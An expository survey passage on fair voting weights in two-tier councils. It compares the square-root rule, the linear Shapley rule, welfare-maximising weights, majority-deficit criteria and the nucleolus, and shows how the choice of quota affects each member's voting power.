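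A citizen of a constituency four times as large now has a quarter of the chance of deciding the vote at home, so the delegate needs four times the power. As long as the constituencies' probabilities are independent, the delegates still vote like independent coin tosses, and the Banzhaf index is still the right measure. In the small council, the fair quota would be 7. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) found in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* that real elections are closer to this case than to coin tosses.

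### Delegates and trustees

After Penrose and Banzhaf, Riker and Shapley (1966) made the next attempt at a fair rule in *Weighted voting*, a RAND Corporation paper later published in 1968. They were responding to the US Supreme Court's rulings on equal representation, and they thought the fair rule depended on the role of a representative.

In their delegate model, the representative passes on whatever the majority at home has decided on a yes-or-no question. They argued that a delegate's Shapley–Shubik index should therefore be proportional to the square root of the constituency's population, although, as Kurz and colleagues point out, they did not prove it. The square root does not fit well with that index. It comes from assuming that citizens vote by tossing coins. Under that assumption the constituency majorities are also coin tosses, so the appropriate index for the council is the Banzhaf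 index.

Their trustee model goes back to Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who held that a representative owes constituents judgement, not obedience. Such representatives are free agents who "seek to satisfy the general interest" of everyone they represent, including those who lost the local vote. Riker and Shapley assumed that a trustee's power is divided equally among all $n_i$ constituents. Each constituent then has $\varphi_i/n_i$, which is equal across constituencies only if the Shapley–Shubik index $\varphi_i$ is proportional to population. They spent little time on this case, and their conclusion is little more than a restatement of the assumption, since the model doesn't explain why citizens would share a free agent's power equally.

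### The linear Shapley rule

In *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, Kurz and colleagues reach the trustee conclusion from a delegate model. They change the model to allow a range of policies and to give people in the same constituency something in common.

Policies lie on a line, such as the possible rates of a tax, and each citizen prefers policies closer to an ideal point. The ideal point of citizen $l$ in constituency $i$ is

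$$\nu^l = t\,\mu_i + \varepsilon^l$$

where $\mu_i$ is a random component shared by the whole constituency, $\varepsilon^l$ is the citizen's own, and $t$ sets how much the shared part counts. All the components are independent, and each kind has the same distribution everywhere. So no constituency leans left or right in general, but on any given issue its citizens will tend to lean together. Each delegate takes the median position of the constituency, the one with half the citizens on either side. The council adopts the position of its weighted median.

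A citizen decides the outcome when they are their constituency's median voter and their delegate is the weighted median. A small shift in the citizen's view then moves the policy by the same amount. Each of the $n_i$ citizens in constituency $i$ is equally likely to be its median voter, so each has a chance of $1/n_i$. This is much smaller than the coin-toss figure because a constituency has only one median voter, whereas everyone on the winning side is decisive in a yes-or-no vote won by a single vote. Who the median voter is doesn't depend on where the median lies, so a citizen's total influence is $1/n_i$ times their delegate's chance of being pivotal.

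The last step is to find the delegate's chance of being pivotal. The delegate's position is $t\mu_i$ plus the median of the citizens' own components, and in a large constituency that median hardly varies. If the own components follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, their median has a variance of about $\pi\sigma^2/(2n)$. For a million citizens, the median's standard deviation is about $\sigma/800$. A shared component with only 1% of the spread of individual opinion would still have a standard deviation about eight times as large as the median's.

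The order of the delegates along the line is therefore nearly always the order of the shared components. For two delegates to change places, what is left of the individual variation must exceed the gap between their shared components, and Kurz and colleagues show that the chance of any such swap is at most a constant times $t^{-2/3}$. Because the shared components are independent draws from one distribution, a delegate's chance of being the weighted median is its Shapley–Shubik index, and citizens have equal influence if

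$$\varphi_i \propto n_i$$

This is the linear Shapley rule. It holds at any quota from one half upwards, but above one half "pivotal" has a weaker meaning, because a range of policies may be unbeatable. There, Kurz and colleagues rely on Shapley and Shubik's interpretation, in which the least enthusiastic delegate whose votes are needed gets its way.

Only one of a million citizens is the median voter, so it may seem odd to call them all influential. Kurz and colleagues therefore also measure a citizen's influence by how far the median moves when that citizen stays at home. If someone to the left of the median abstains, the median moves slightly to the right. With ideal points spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected shift is $1/[2(n+1)]$. Doubling the population halves this shift, so the delegates again need power in proportion to population.

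The linear Shapley rule and the square-root rule lead to opposite conclusions about the small council's two quotas. At a quota of 6, a large delegate's Shapley–Shubik index is 30% and a small delegate's is 13.3%. At a quota of 7, the figures are 35% and 10%.

| Citizen's chance of deciding the outcome | Quota 6 | Quota 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss votes, constituency of 4 million | 1 in 5,013 | 1 in 5,013 |
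| Coin-toss votes, constituency of 1 million | 1 in 5,013 | 1 in 10,027 |
| Median model, constituency of 4 million | 1 in 13.3 million | 1 in 11.4 million |
| Median model, constituency of 1 million | 1 in 7.5 million | 1 in 10 million |

In the median model, the quota that exactly equalizes influence when citizens vote by coin toss gives citizens of the small constituencies nearly 1.8 times the influence of the others. A quota of 7 reduces their advantage to 14%.

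The model ignores that delegates often stray from the median view at home, that some social groups vote less than others, and that many decisions involve more than one dimension. The argument about the council still holds when delegates stray, because it does not matter how a constituency arrives at its position so long as the shared component dominates. The $1/n$ no longer holds, however, because it requires a delegate who follows the median citizen.

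*On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) argues that even chances like one in ten million are worth equalising, because people care about the ratio between citizens' chances, however small. Small chances can also carry large stakes. A voter who thinks that one outcome is worth $100 to each of ten million fellow citizens holds, in effect, a ticket in a billion-dollar lottery. Politicians respond to these chances too, and the paper cites several studies that found more public money going to places with more political influence.

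### How much polarisation the linear rule needs

The derivation works when the shared component dominates the delegates' positions. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* also covers the opposite case, where $t$ is zero and all citizens' views are independent. In that case, the square-root rule applies again.

The reason is that large constituencies produce moderate delegates. The median of four million independent opinions varies half as much as the median of one million, so the larger constituency's delegate is twice as likely to be found right at the centre, where the council's decision usually falls. Kurz and colleagues prove a general result for councils with many delegates. If $w_i$ is a delegate's weight and $f_i(M)$ is the probability density of its position at the common centre $M$, the ratio of two delegates' chances of being pivotal approaches

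$$\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} \to \frac{w_i\, f_i(M)}{w_j\, f_j(M)}$$

A constituency with four times the population has an $f_i(M)$ twice as large, so giving its delegate twice the votes makes that delegate pivotal four times as often, as fairness requires. *Equal Representation in Two-tier Voting Systems* (Maaser and Napel, 2007) had already found support for square-root weights in simulations, which also suggest that limit results like this one are a reasonable guide for councils of ten to fifty members.

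The agreement with Penrose is partly luck. In his model, citizens of a constituency four times as large have half the influence at home, and their delegate has no advantage in the council. When the options lie on a line, these citizens have a quarter of the influence at home, but their delegate's central position makes up enough of the loss to leave them with half overall. Kurz and colleagues checked cases with more than two options but not a continuous range, and found that the two effects do not generally combine into a square root. The result also does not extend to quotas above one half, since they report in the 2012 paper that the best exponent for independent voters rises above 0.5 as the quota goes up.

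The result also breaks down when citizens of the same constituency have anything much in common. If both components are normal, with variances $\sigma_H^2$ for the shared one and $\sigma_G^2$ for the individual one, then

$$\frac{f_i(M)}{f_j(M)} = \left(\frac{\pi\sigma_G^2/(2n_i) + \sigma_H^2}{\pi\sigma_G^2/(2n_j) + \sigma_H^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

The table applies this to constituencies of four million and one million in a council with many members. The last column shows the ratio of votes that would give citizens of both constituencies equal influence.

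| Shared variance as a fraction of individual variance | Large delegate's advantage from being central | Fair ratio of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 in a million | 1.36 | 2.94 |
| 8 in a million | 1.07 | 3.75 |
| 100 in a million | 1.01 | 3.98 |

The fraction in the first column is almost equal to the correlation between the opinions of two citizens of the same constituency. A correlation of one in ten thousand, far too small for any opinion poll to detect, raises the fair ratio from two to almost four, so Kurz and colleagues are right to call the independence assumption "knife-edge".

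They simulated simple majority voting in the 50 US states with the District of Columbia, and in the 28 countries then in the European Union. For each level of polarisation, they looked for the exponent $\alpha$ that brought citizens closest to equal influence when votes were proportional to $n^\alpha$. With independent voters, the best exponent was about 0.5. It rose steeply as shared variance increased from zero to a few millionths, but never quite reached 1. When they instead chose votes so that the Shapley–Shubik index was proportional to $n^\alpha$, the best exponent was almost exactly 1 for polarised electorates. As polarisation rose, this method also left less inequality than votes proportional to $n^\alpha$, by a factor of five for the American data and twenty for the European.

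### Proportional power without proportional votes

Targeting the index works better than making votes proportional to population because many different sets of votes produce the same winning coalitions, so power changes in jumps. Kurz and colleagues consider four constituencies with 42%, 25%, 24% and 9% of the population. Under a simple majority, votes in these proportions give the largest constituency a Shapley–Shubik index of 50% and each of the others 16.7%, so the one with 9% of the people has as much power as the one with 25%. Votes of 40, 25, 25 and 10 give indices of 41.7%, 25%, 25% and 8.3%, very close to the population shares.

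The linear Shapley rule therefore leaves the designer with an inverse problem. If $\bar n$ is the list of population shares, $\tilde q$ the quota and $w$ the list of votes, the task is to find the votes that minimise the distance between power and population:

$$\min_w \;\lVert \varphi(\tilde q; w) - \bar n \rVert$$

When there are many constituencies, setting each one's voting weight equal to its population is a sensible first attempt. It goes wrong mostly when there are few constituencies, when their populations are very unequal, or when the quota is close to 100%.

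To see how much the difference matters in a council of realistic size, Kurz and colleagues simulated the 28 EU countries at a hypothetical quota of 50% and at the 74% quota (260 of 352 votes) that the Treaty of Nice required. They drew individual opinions evenly from a range one unit wide, added a shared national component of increasing strength, and recorded how often each country's delegate was pivotal. They measured unfairness by summing, over all citizens, the absolute difference between a citizen's influence and an equal share.

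Votes chosen by the linear Shapley rule gave a fairer result than votes proportional to population at both quotas and at every level of polarisation. Their unfairness fell almost to zero once the standard deviation of the shared component reached a thousandth of the range of individual opinion. Votes proportional to population did noticeably worse at the 74% quota than at 50%. So votes and power still differ even with 28 members.

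In a council with very few members, it is unclear what an equal say would mean. Suppose there are two constituencies, one twenty times the size of the other, and people within each nearly always agree. Under simple majority, the larger constituency decides everything if it has more votes. If the two have the same number of votes, the smaller can block the larger, although it contains only one in twenty-one of the people. Kurz and colleagues consider it very debatable which is fairer, and they study councils with many members partly to avoid such cases.

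### Which correlation a constitution should assume

Everyone in this debate accepts that a constitution should be written from behind a veil of ignorance, without regard to which countries are currently conservative or rich. They disagree about which differences between constituencies the designer may still take into account. Maaser and Napel (2009) ask this question because the answer determines whether the square root rule or the linear rule is right. Arguments from total welfare divide in the same way, supporting square roots if citizens form their opinions independently and proportionality if they think alike.

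The most direct objection to independence concerns constituency boundaries. Kurz and colleagues argue that if citizens really were interchangeable, nobody could object to redrawing the boundaries to make all constituencies equal, which would remove the need for weights. People do object, on this view, because a constituency is a group with its own history, language or economy, and members of such groups tend to share opinions.

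This argument works well against anyone who believes that citizens are in fact interchangeable. It is less effective against someone who treats them as interchangeable on principle, or who thinks that borders matter for law and administration but not for most of the questions that come before the council. Yet a defender of the square root has to claim that citizens of the same country agree almost no more often than strangers do, because a correlation of a few millionths already moves the fair weights most of the way towards proportionality.

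Felsenthal and Machover raise a different objection, that a measure meant to depend on the rules alone should not assume correlation. They argue that Straffin's shared probability makes the members behave like clones, so the Shapley–Shubik index derived from it is no longer truly a priori. The linear Shapley rule escapes part of this criticism because its delegates are independent of each other and every citizen's ideal point has the same distribution. The correlation is between citizens of the same country, and it favours no country and no side.

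Kirsch accepts that votes are correlated but still recommends the square root. He judges fairness differently, by how closely the council's votes track a referendum, but correlation affects this test in much the same way. He studies two sources of agreement. The first is a "collective bias", such as the influence of a church or a strong tradition, that pushes a whole country towards yes or no. If this bias is as strong in large countries as in small ones, fair votes are proportional to population. If it weakens as countries grow, because large populations are more mixed, fair votes can grow as any power of population between the square root and proportionality. For example, if the bias shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the population, votes should grow like $n^{3/4}$, so a country four times as large should get 2.8 times the votes.

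In his second model, citizens influence each other directly, much as the atoms in a magnet tend to line up. The square root rule is more robust here. It stays correct as long as the pull towards agreement is below a threshold, above which the fair voting weights jump to being proportional to population. So the fragility that Kurz and colleagues found depends on the kind of correlation. The square root rule fails when events and traditions affect everybody in a country at once, but it still holds under mild imitation among neighbours.

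Kirsch gives three reasons for preferring square roots in a constitution. The first is that correlations change within a few years, while constitutions are meant to last. This is a good reason not to fit the votes to last year's polls, but it does not make independence a better guess than a moderate correlation. The second is that churches, parties and unions are losing influence over voters, at least in the West. This argument relies on a forecast, and the decline would have to go very far before voters were close to independent. The third is that protecting small countries from large ones matters more than the reverse. This is a respectable reason to favour small countries, but it is a different aim from giving every citizen an equal say, and a designer who relies on it should say so.

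Kurz and colleagues decline to recommend a rule for the EU Council. They think interchangeable voters may be the right assumption for a federation such as the United States, where people often move between states, but that shared opinions are more plausible for nations, university faculties or the branches of a sports club. If the aim is equal influence, the linear Shapley rule has the stronger case for a union of nations, because it works with almost any amount of shared opinion, while the square root rule works with hardly any.

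They also suggest a compromise, with different weights for different subjects. Countries might differ little over competition policy, where square-root weights could be fair, but a lot over farming, or over fisheries, where some have long coastlines and others have none. Members would then also have to agree on which subject each proposal belongs to, and those who stood to gain from a different set of weights would have a reason to dispute the classification.

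## Setting the target: welfare, majority will and shares of a budget

A designer can also judge weights by how much citizens benefit from the council's decisions. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, look for the voting rule that maximizes the total expected utility of a union's people, however unequally it is distributed.

### Weighting delegates by the margin behind them

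Suppose a delegate votes yes because 62% of the constituency favour a proposal and 38% oppose it. In a constituency of one million, 240,000 more people gain from passing it than from rejecting it. The other delegates see only the yes, not the margin, so the best available estimate is the average margin behind a yes from that constituency. If $u_k$ is what citizen $k$ gains when the proposal passes (negative for a loss) and $C_i$ is the set of citizens in constituency $i$, the weight is

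$$w_i = E\Big[\sum_{k \in C_i} u_k \;\Big|\; \text{delegate } i \text{ votes yes}\Big]$$

Barberà and Jackson prove that these weights, with a simple majority, maximize total expected utility if opinions in different constituencies are independent and the average margin behind a constituency's vote is the same for a no vote as for a yes vote.

The smallest example has three constituencies with one, one and three citizens, who vote by coin toss. Each citizen gains 1 if their side wins and loses 1 if it loses. In the constituency of three, the margin between the two sides is 3 votes a quarter of the time and 1 vote otherwise, so it averages 1.5. If the delegates' weights match the average margins of 1, 1 and 1.5, any two delegates can pass a proposal, but if they match the populations of 1, 1 and 3, the third delegate decides alone.

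A delegate's Banzhaf index also equals its chance of winning minus its chance of losing, so a constituency's expected gain is its average margin times that index. Under the first rule, every delegate has an index of 1/2, and the total gain is (1 + 1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.75. Under the second, the third delegate has an index of 1 and the others 0, so the total is only 1.5.

If citizens vote by tossing coins, the average margin equals the number of citizens times the chance that any one of them swings the local vote. The average margin is about 798 people in a constituency of one million and about 1,596 in one of four million, so it grows with the square root of the population. Here the square root again applies, but under the welfare aim it sets the votes directly, so there is no need to search for votes that produce a given power.

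Barberà and Jackson replace the coin-tossers with blocks, such as farmers or union members, who always agree among themselves but vote independently of other blocks. Suppose every block has one million people. A constituency of one million is then a single block, with a margin of one million. A constituency of four million has four blocks and an average margin of 1.5 million, so it gets only one and a half times the weight. With many blocks, weight grows roughly as the square root of population. If instead every constituency has the same number of blocks, say three, the average margin is always half the population, and weights are proportional to population.

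Barberà and Jackson use this model to compare two sets of weights for the European Union's Council. Weights calculated from blocks of one million people account for 96% of the variation in the votes of the Nice Treaty of 2000, while population accounts for 81%. The draft Constitution of 2003 made votes proportional to population, which fits the other version of the model. Barberà and Jackson suspect that reality is somewhere between the two versions, since Malta surely has more than one block but fewer than Germany.

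Their formula also gives a quota. If opponents of a change have $\gamma$ times as much at stake as its supporters, the change should pass only when the yes votes outweigh the no votes by a factor of $\gamma$, which means a quota of $\gamma/(\gamma+1)$ of the total weight. For example, the quota is two-thirds when opponents have twice as much at stake. The weights stay the same whatever the value of $\gamma$.

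Aiming to maximize welfare can treat citizens very unequally. In the table, two constituencies have one citizen each, the third has a growing number of citizens, and everyone votes by coin toss. The percentages are a citizen's chance of getting their way, converted from Barberà and Jackson's expected utilities.

| Citizens in third constituency | Its best weight (others have 1) | Chance of getting their way, citizen of a small constituency | Chance, citizen of the third |
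|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 1.875 | 75% | 59.4% |
| 7 | 2.19 | 50% | 65.6% |

When the third constituency has seven citizens, its delegate outweighs the other two together, and those two become null members. Total utility is at its maximum, but citizens of the small constituencies now get the outcome they want only when the third delegate happens to vote for it.

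### The highest average or the most equal result

Beisbart and Hartmann (2010), in *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules under interstate utility dependencies*, judge rules by the average expected utility per person and by how equally that utility is spread. They build on results from Beisbart and Bovens (2007). If people in the same state have independent interests, square-root weights with a simple majority give the highest average and come close to the most equal spread. If people in the same state have identical interests, proportional weights give the highest average, while equal weights give the most equal spread.

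In the five-member council with two constituencies of four million and three of one million, a higher average chance of getting one's way conflicts with an equal chance for everyone. If everyone in a constituency always agrees, one vote per million people lets citizens of the large constituencies get their way 75% of the time and the others 62.5%, an average of 71.6% over all eleven million. With one vote per delegate, everybody gets their way 68.75% of the time. Switching to one vote per delegate therefore lowers the rate by 6.25 percentage points for eight million people and raises it by the same amount for three million.

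The conflict usually arises. Beisbart and Hartmann find that if people in a state share even a small part of their interests, the results are close to those for identical interests. A small shared element affects the square-root rule in the same way.

Aiming only for equality can also lead to very high quotas, which produced the most equal outcomes in simulations of the 27 members of the European Union. Hardly any proposal can pass at such a quota, so everyone's expected gain shrinks towards zero, and the differences between members shrink too.

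Beisbart and Hartmann also drop the assumption that states are independent of each other, which Barberà and Jackson's proof needs. If Spain and Portugal usually want the same things, a yes vote from Spain is also evidence about what Portugal wants, and the best rule may no longer be a list of weights. In the worst case, it needs a separate outcome for each of the 134 million ways in which 27 states can vote. Beisbart and Hartmann therefore use only weights of the form $n^\alpha$ and search for the best exponent. When the citizens of each state have identical interests, the best exponent is 1 if the states are independent. It falls to 0.66 when the whole union shares a moderate common tendency, and to 0.74 when eastern and western states each have their own. If those two tendencies are exactly opposed, it returns to 1.

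### When each further success is worth less

Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Apportionment*, arrive at weights between equal and proportional by changing how they measure a citizen's welfare. They make it depend on the share $p$ of decisions that match the citizen's wishes, through a function $\psi(p)$ that rises more and more slowly. Someone who already wins nine votes in ten gains less from another win than someone who wins five in ten. The best weights, used with a simple majority, are then

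$$w_c \propto n_c\,\psi'(\pi_c)$$

where $n_c$ is the population of country $c$, $\pi_c$ is how often its citizens get their way, and $\psi'$ is the value of slightly more success. Citizens of large countries win more often, so $\psi'$ is smaller for them and votes rise more slowly than population. European politicians call this pattern "degressive proportionality": a larger country never has fewer votes than a smaller one, but has fewer per person.

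Suppose a union has one country of six million people and five of one million, and people within each country always agree. If votes are proportional to population, the large country decides everything, so its citizens always win and the others win half the time. Weights of 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 let the small countries win when all five oppose the large one, which happens in one case in 32. The large country's citizens now win 96.9% of the time and the others 53.1%. If welfare counted only successes, the change would lower it, because six million people each lose as much as each of the other five million gains. With $\psi(p) = \sqrt{p}$, total welfare rises slightly, from 9.54 to 9.55 million. The formula gives the large country about 4.4 times the weight of a small one, and any ratio between 3 and 5 produces the same winning coalitions.

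Koriyama and colleagues show that proportional and equal weights are the two extremes of this scale. If $\psi$ is a straight line, the best weights are proportional to population. If it bends so sharply that only the worst-off citizen counts, every country should have the same weight. Unlike the square-root rule, this result holds even when opinions within a country are correlated. It still requires opinions to be independent between countries, so a group of countries that always agreed would have to count as a single large one.

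The argument depends on why $\psi$ should curve. Koriyama and colleagues derive the curve from a series of decisions, each worth a dollar to the winner, and the usual assumption that each extra dollar matters less. They admit that some decisions work the other way. Sanctions may be useless unless a council renews them several times, so a supporter gains more from the last success than from the first. A council's decisions may also affect only a small part of a citizen's welfare. One more success is then worth nearly the same to everyone, so $\psi$ is nearly straight and the best weights are nearly proportional.

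Koriyama and colleagues also let the curve represent the designer's dislike of inequality. The argument then no longer depends on how citizens' utility behaves, but the amount of curvature becomes an ethical choice with no measurement to base it on. The weights also take some work to compute, because the success rates in the formula depend on the weights.

### Following the popular vote

A council can pass a proposal that most citizens oppose. In 1999, Felsenthal and Machover proposed designing councils to minimise the average "majority deficit", which is the size of the larger camp among all citizens minus the number who agree with the council's decision. The deficit is zero when the council sides with the majority.

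In the earlier example with constituencies of one, one and three citizens, the five citizens can vote in 32 ways. The minority wins in six of them if the third delegate decides alone, and in two if each delegate has one vote. In each of these cases the winning side has one citizen fewer than the losing side, so the average deficit over all 32 is 0.19 under the first rule and 0.06 under the second.

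Barberà and Jackson distinguish this aim from their own because it ignores how large the majority is when the majority wins. However, the two aims can lead to different rules only if some citizens have more at stake than others. The size of the larger camp does not depend on the council's rule, so minimising the average deficit is the same as maximising the average number of satisfied citizens.

Kirsch's "democracy deficit" compares margins instead of camps. Let $S_i$ be the yes votes minus the no votes in constituency $i$, and let $\chi_i$ be +1 if its delegate votes yes and −1 if not. The deficit is the average squared gap between the margin in a referendum and the margin in the council:

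$$\Delta = E\Big[\Big(\sum_i S_i - \sum_i w_i\,\chi_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

If constituencies are independent and lean neither way, the democracy deficit is a sum of separate terms, one for each constituency. Each term, $E\big[(|S_i| - w_i)^2\big]$, is smallest when $w_i$ is the average margin, so Kirsch's aim leads to the same weights as Barberà and Jackson's. The democracy deficit is a less exact measure of a council's decisions than the majority deficit, because it can change when the weights change but no decision does. In the three-constituency example, weights of 1, 1 and 1 give a democracy deficit of 1, and weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 give 0.75, although the same coalitions win in both cases.

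All these formulas need the average margin in each constituency, which depends on how closely its citizens' votes move together. Ballesteros, Naumkin and Toth (2025), in *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure*, estimate this from past votes. They use the magnet model that Kirsch applied to voters who influence each other. Each country has a coupling strength $J$, which is zero for independent voters, and the model's behaviour changes abruptly at $J = 1$. The analyst squares the country's margin in each past vote and takes the average. For a population of $N$ this average is close to

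$$\frac{N}{1-J} \;\text{ if } J<1, \qquad m^2N^2 \;\text{ if } J>1,$$

where $m$ is the largest solution of $\tanh(Jm) = m$. Working backwards from the data gives $J$, and $J$ gives the weight. If the squared margins in a country of one million average four million, $J$ is 0.75 and the average margin is about 1,600 people, twice the figure for independent voters. At $J = 1.1$, a typical vote would split about 75 to 25, and the average margin would be half the population.

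The method is quick for populations of any size, but it cannot distinguish values of $J$ very close to 1. Ordinary election results may fall in that range, since a typical 55 to 45 split implies a $J$ of about 1.003. A designer who only wants weights could avoid the problem by averaging the observed margins directly. Finding suitable votes is harder, because citizens seldom vote on the questions that reach a council. Barberà and Jackson used opinion polls for their preliminary estimates. Kirsch's warning that such correlations change within a few years applies to any weights fitted this way.

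### Shares of a budget

When a council divides a fixed sum, more for one member means less for another. Here, Le Breton, Montero and Zaporozhets (2012) argue in *Voting power in the EU council of ministers and fair decision making* for measuring power with the nucleolus instead of the Shapley–Shubik index. Koriyama and colleagues describe the matching fairness target as making citizens' power, by this measure, as equal as possible.

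A winning coalition could vote itself the whole budget, so its complaint about a proposed division is the budget minus what its members receive. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

In the voting system [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], the Shapley–Shubik index gives A 60% and the others 10% each. If the members divided a budget that way, the four small members would receive 40%. Together they have enough votes to take everything, so their complaint, the share they could take but don't receive, is 60%. A and any one small member also have enough votes, but they receive 70%, so their complaint is 30%. Moving money from A to the others reduces the larger complaint until the two are equal, which happens when A has three-sevenths and each of the others has one-seventh. Both kinds of coalition then receive four-sevenths. This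 division is the nucleolus, and here it matches the shares of the votes.

The main argument for it comes from bargaining. Montero (2001), in *The Nucleolus as a Consistent Power Index in Noncooperative Majority Games*, studies a model in which a randomly drawn member proposes a division, which takes effect if a winning coalition accepts it. If each member's chance of proposing equals its share in the nucleolus, its expected payment can equal that share too. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices do not have this property. If A made 60% of the proposals in the example and delay cost nothing, the small members would find A too expensive as a partner. Each would offer money to the other three small members instead, and A would end up with about 53% on average.

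The nucleolus does not always equal the vote shares. Suppose the five partners in Kurz and Napel's research venture have 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 votes, in proportion to what they paid. With a simple majority of 5, the nucleolus gives each large partner two-sevenths and each small partner one-seventh. With a quota of 6, it gives them a third and a ninth, which are exactly their vote shares. Kurz, Napel and Nohn, in *The nucleolus of large majority games*, establish a condition that guarantees the two distributions are equal.

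Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz, in *Key drivers of EU budget allocation*, test whether political power or countries' needs explain who receives the European Union's money, and conclude that the nucleolus is a good alternative to the Shapley–Shubik index. This is some evidence that the nucleolus describes how governments bargain. Using it as a standard of fairness needs a further argument, because a poor region's claim on a common fund has little to do with how many coalitions its government could join. The definition also assumes that a winning coalition may leave everyone else with nothing, which few unions would tolerate for long.

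### Does political equality require equal power?

The choice between these targets partly reflects an old division among defenders of democracy. *Proportional representation*, a thesis on fairness in elections, places John Stuart Mill among those who value democracy for the good laws and policies it produces, and Peter Singer and Jeremy Waldron among those who value it for treating people as equals. There are serious objections to equal influence for every citizen, although it looks like the natural target for the second group.

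The hardest objection for supporters of equal voting power concerns people who agree. In a constituency where everyone always votes the same way, the local vote is never close, so no citizen is ever pivotal. If that is true of every constituency, all citizens have the same power, zero, even if a single delegate decides everything. Yet in the five-member council, weighted by population, some of them get their way 75% of the time and others 62.5%. A standard that treats these citizens as equal seems to measure the wrong thing. A rule can also equalize power by making everyone weak, as unanimity does among equal members. The standard also ignores what people have at stake. A tariff on sugar beet matters far more to a beet farmer than to someone who buys a bag of sugar.

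The best reply is that getting your way is different from having a say. A subject who shares all of a dictator's opinions always gets what they want but has no power. In Barberà and Jackson's example with seven citizens in the third constituency, the citizens of the small constituencies still get their way half the time, though no change in their votes could alter a decision. They can reasonably object that others rule them, however high total welfare is. According to Koriyama and colleagues, Amartya Sen and others have argued that people value being decisive for its own sake. Measuring total welfare also requires comparing different people's gains, and those who lose votes because of that comparison have reason to dispute it.

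When everyone votes by coin toss, equal power and equal success do not conflict, since citizens with equal chances of being pivotal also get their way equally often. Equal power no longer guarantees equal success when opinions are correlated, as they are in real constituencies. A defender of equal power can answer the objection about people who agree by saying that citizens share in the power their constituency exercises together, but must then explain how that power is divided among them. Riker and Shapley assumed that it is divided equally.

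A designer can also combine the aims by maximising welfare on condition that no member is null. In the seven-citizen example, giving each delegate one vote meets that condition but lowers total expected utility from 2.19 to 2.09.

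## Choosing the quota, and when weights match power

Moving the quota by one vote can change who has power, as Luxembourg's position in the Council of 1958 showed. Petróczy and Csató illustrate this with a committee whose members A, B and C have 4, 2 and 1 votes. The table gives their Shapley–Shubik shares at every quota from 3 to 7. The last column gives the committee's decisiveness, the share of its eight possible coalitions that can pass a proposal.

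| Quota | A | B | C | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| *Share of votes* | *57.1%* | *28.6%* | *14.3%* | |

No quota produces power in the ratio 4:2:1. Quotas of 3 and 5 come closest, but the absolute differences between shares of power and votes still add up to 23.8 percentage points. Simple majority, a quota of 4, does worst, with 85.7 points, because A then decides every vote alone.

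To see where the jumps come from, take a member with $w$ votes. It is pivotal when the other yes votes total at least $q - w$ but less than $q$. Call this range the member's window. C has one vote, so its window contains only the total $q - 1$. A and B can supply 0, 2, 4 or 6 votes, which are all even, so C is a null member whenever the quota is even. When the quota is odd, C has exactly as much power as B. (The table in the paper agrees with this, but the remark beside it swaps odd and even.)

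The quota of 3 is also less than half of the seven votes, so A could pass a proposal while B and C together passed its opposite. Decisiveness above 50% is a sign of this problem, which designers normally avoid by requiring more than half of the votes.

Three members are an extreme case, but large bodies can have similar jumps. *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights* (2016) notes that under an arbitrary weighted rule, the Shapley values can change sharply when the quota changes slightly. A designer who already has a list of weights should therefore calculate the power shares at every quota under consideration.

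### When power approaches weight

The mismatch shrinks when a body has many members and none has a large share of the votes. Abraham Neyman proved this for the Shapley–Shubik index in 1982. In Kurz's restatement, the total gap between power shares and vote shares can be made as small as desired if every member's vote share is small enough and the quota is far enough from 0 and 100% relative to the largest share. The quota condition is needed because at 100% every member has a veto, so all have equal power even if some have fifty times as many votes as others.

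Straffin's version of the index, in which all members vote yes with the same random probability $p$, makes the result easier to understand. If all the members are small, the yes votes total close to a fraction $p$ of all votes, so the outcome is in doubt only when $p$ is close to the quota. In those cases the others' total is spread smoothly around the quota, so the chance that it falls in a member's window is proportional to the window's width, which is the member's weight. Since $p$ is as likely to be near 85% as near 50%, the argument works equally well at both quotas.

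*Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) cites a proof by Jelnov and Tauman that, if weights are chosen at random with all possible divisions of the votes equally likely, the expected ratio of Shapley–Shubik power to weight approaches 1 as the number of members grows. This is an average, so the ratio in a particular council may be far from 1.

A small total gap can also hide a large error for one member. Suppose 26 members have two votes each and one has a single vote. If the quota is even, the member with one vote is null, like Luxembourg in 1958. If the quota is odd, that member has the same power as everyone else, 3.7%, which is almost twice its 1.9% share of the votes. The total gap is less than four percentage points in both cases. Adding more members with two votes shrinks the gap further, but the member with one vote still has either no power or nearly twice its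 share of the votes.

For this reason, theorems about the *ratio* of two members' power need stricter conditions. Ines Lindner and Machover proved in 2004 that this ratio approaches the ratio of the members' votes as the body grows, provided that each member's share of the total vanishes and that the members with the same weight as either of the two together keep a fixed part of it. Kurz (2014), in *Ready for the design of voting rules?*, summarises their result as holding for the Shapley–Shubik index at any quota, but for the Banzhaf index only at a quota of one half. The Banzhaf version is called the "Penrose limit theorem" because Lionel Penrose suggested it in 1952. Kurz conjectured that it also holds at every other quota, but found a counterexample four years later.

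### Why Banzhaf power drifts away from weight

In the counterexample, half the members have two votes each and the other half have one. As the body grows, each member's share of the votes approaches zero, and under Shapley–Shubik the power ratio between a member with two votes and a member with one approaches two. Under Banzhaf, the ratio approaches two only at a quota of one half. At a quota of 85%, it is only 1.6, even with a million members.

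A member's Banzhaf index is based on the number of coalitions for which it is pivotal. Any winning coalition without the member still wins if the member joins, so that count equals the number of winning coalitions that include the member minus the number that do not. The index therefore depends on how far the share of winning coalitions that include the member exceeds 50%.

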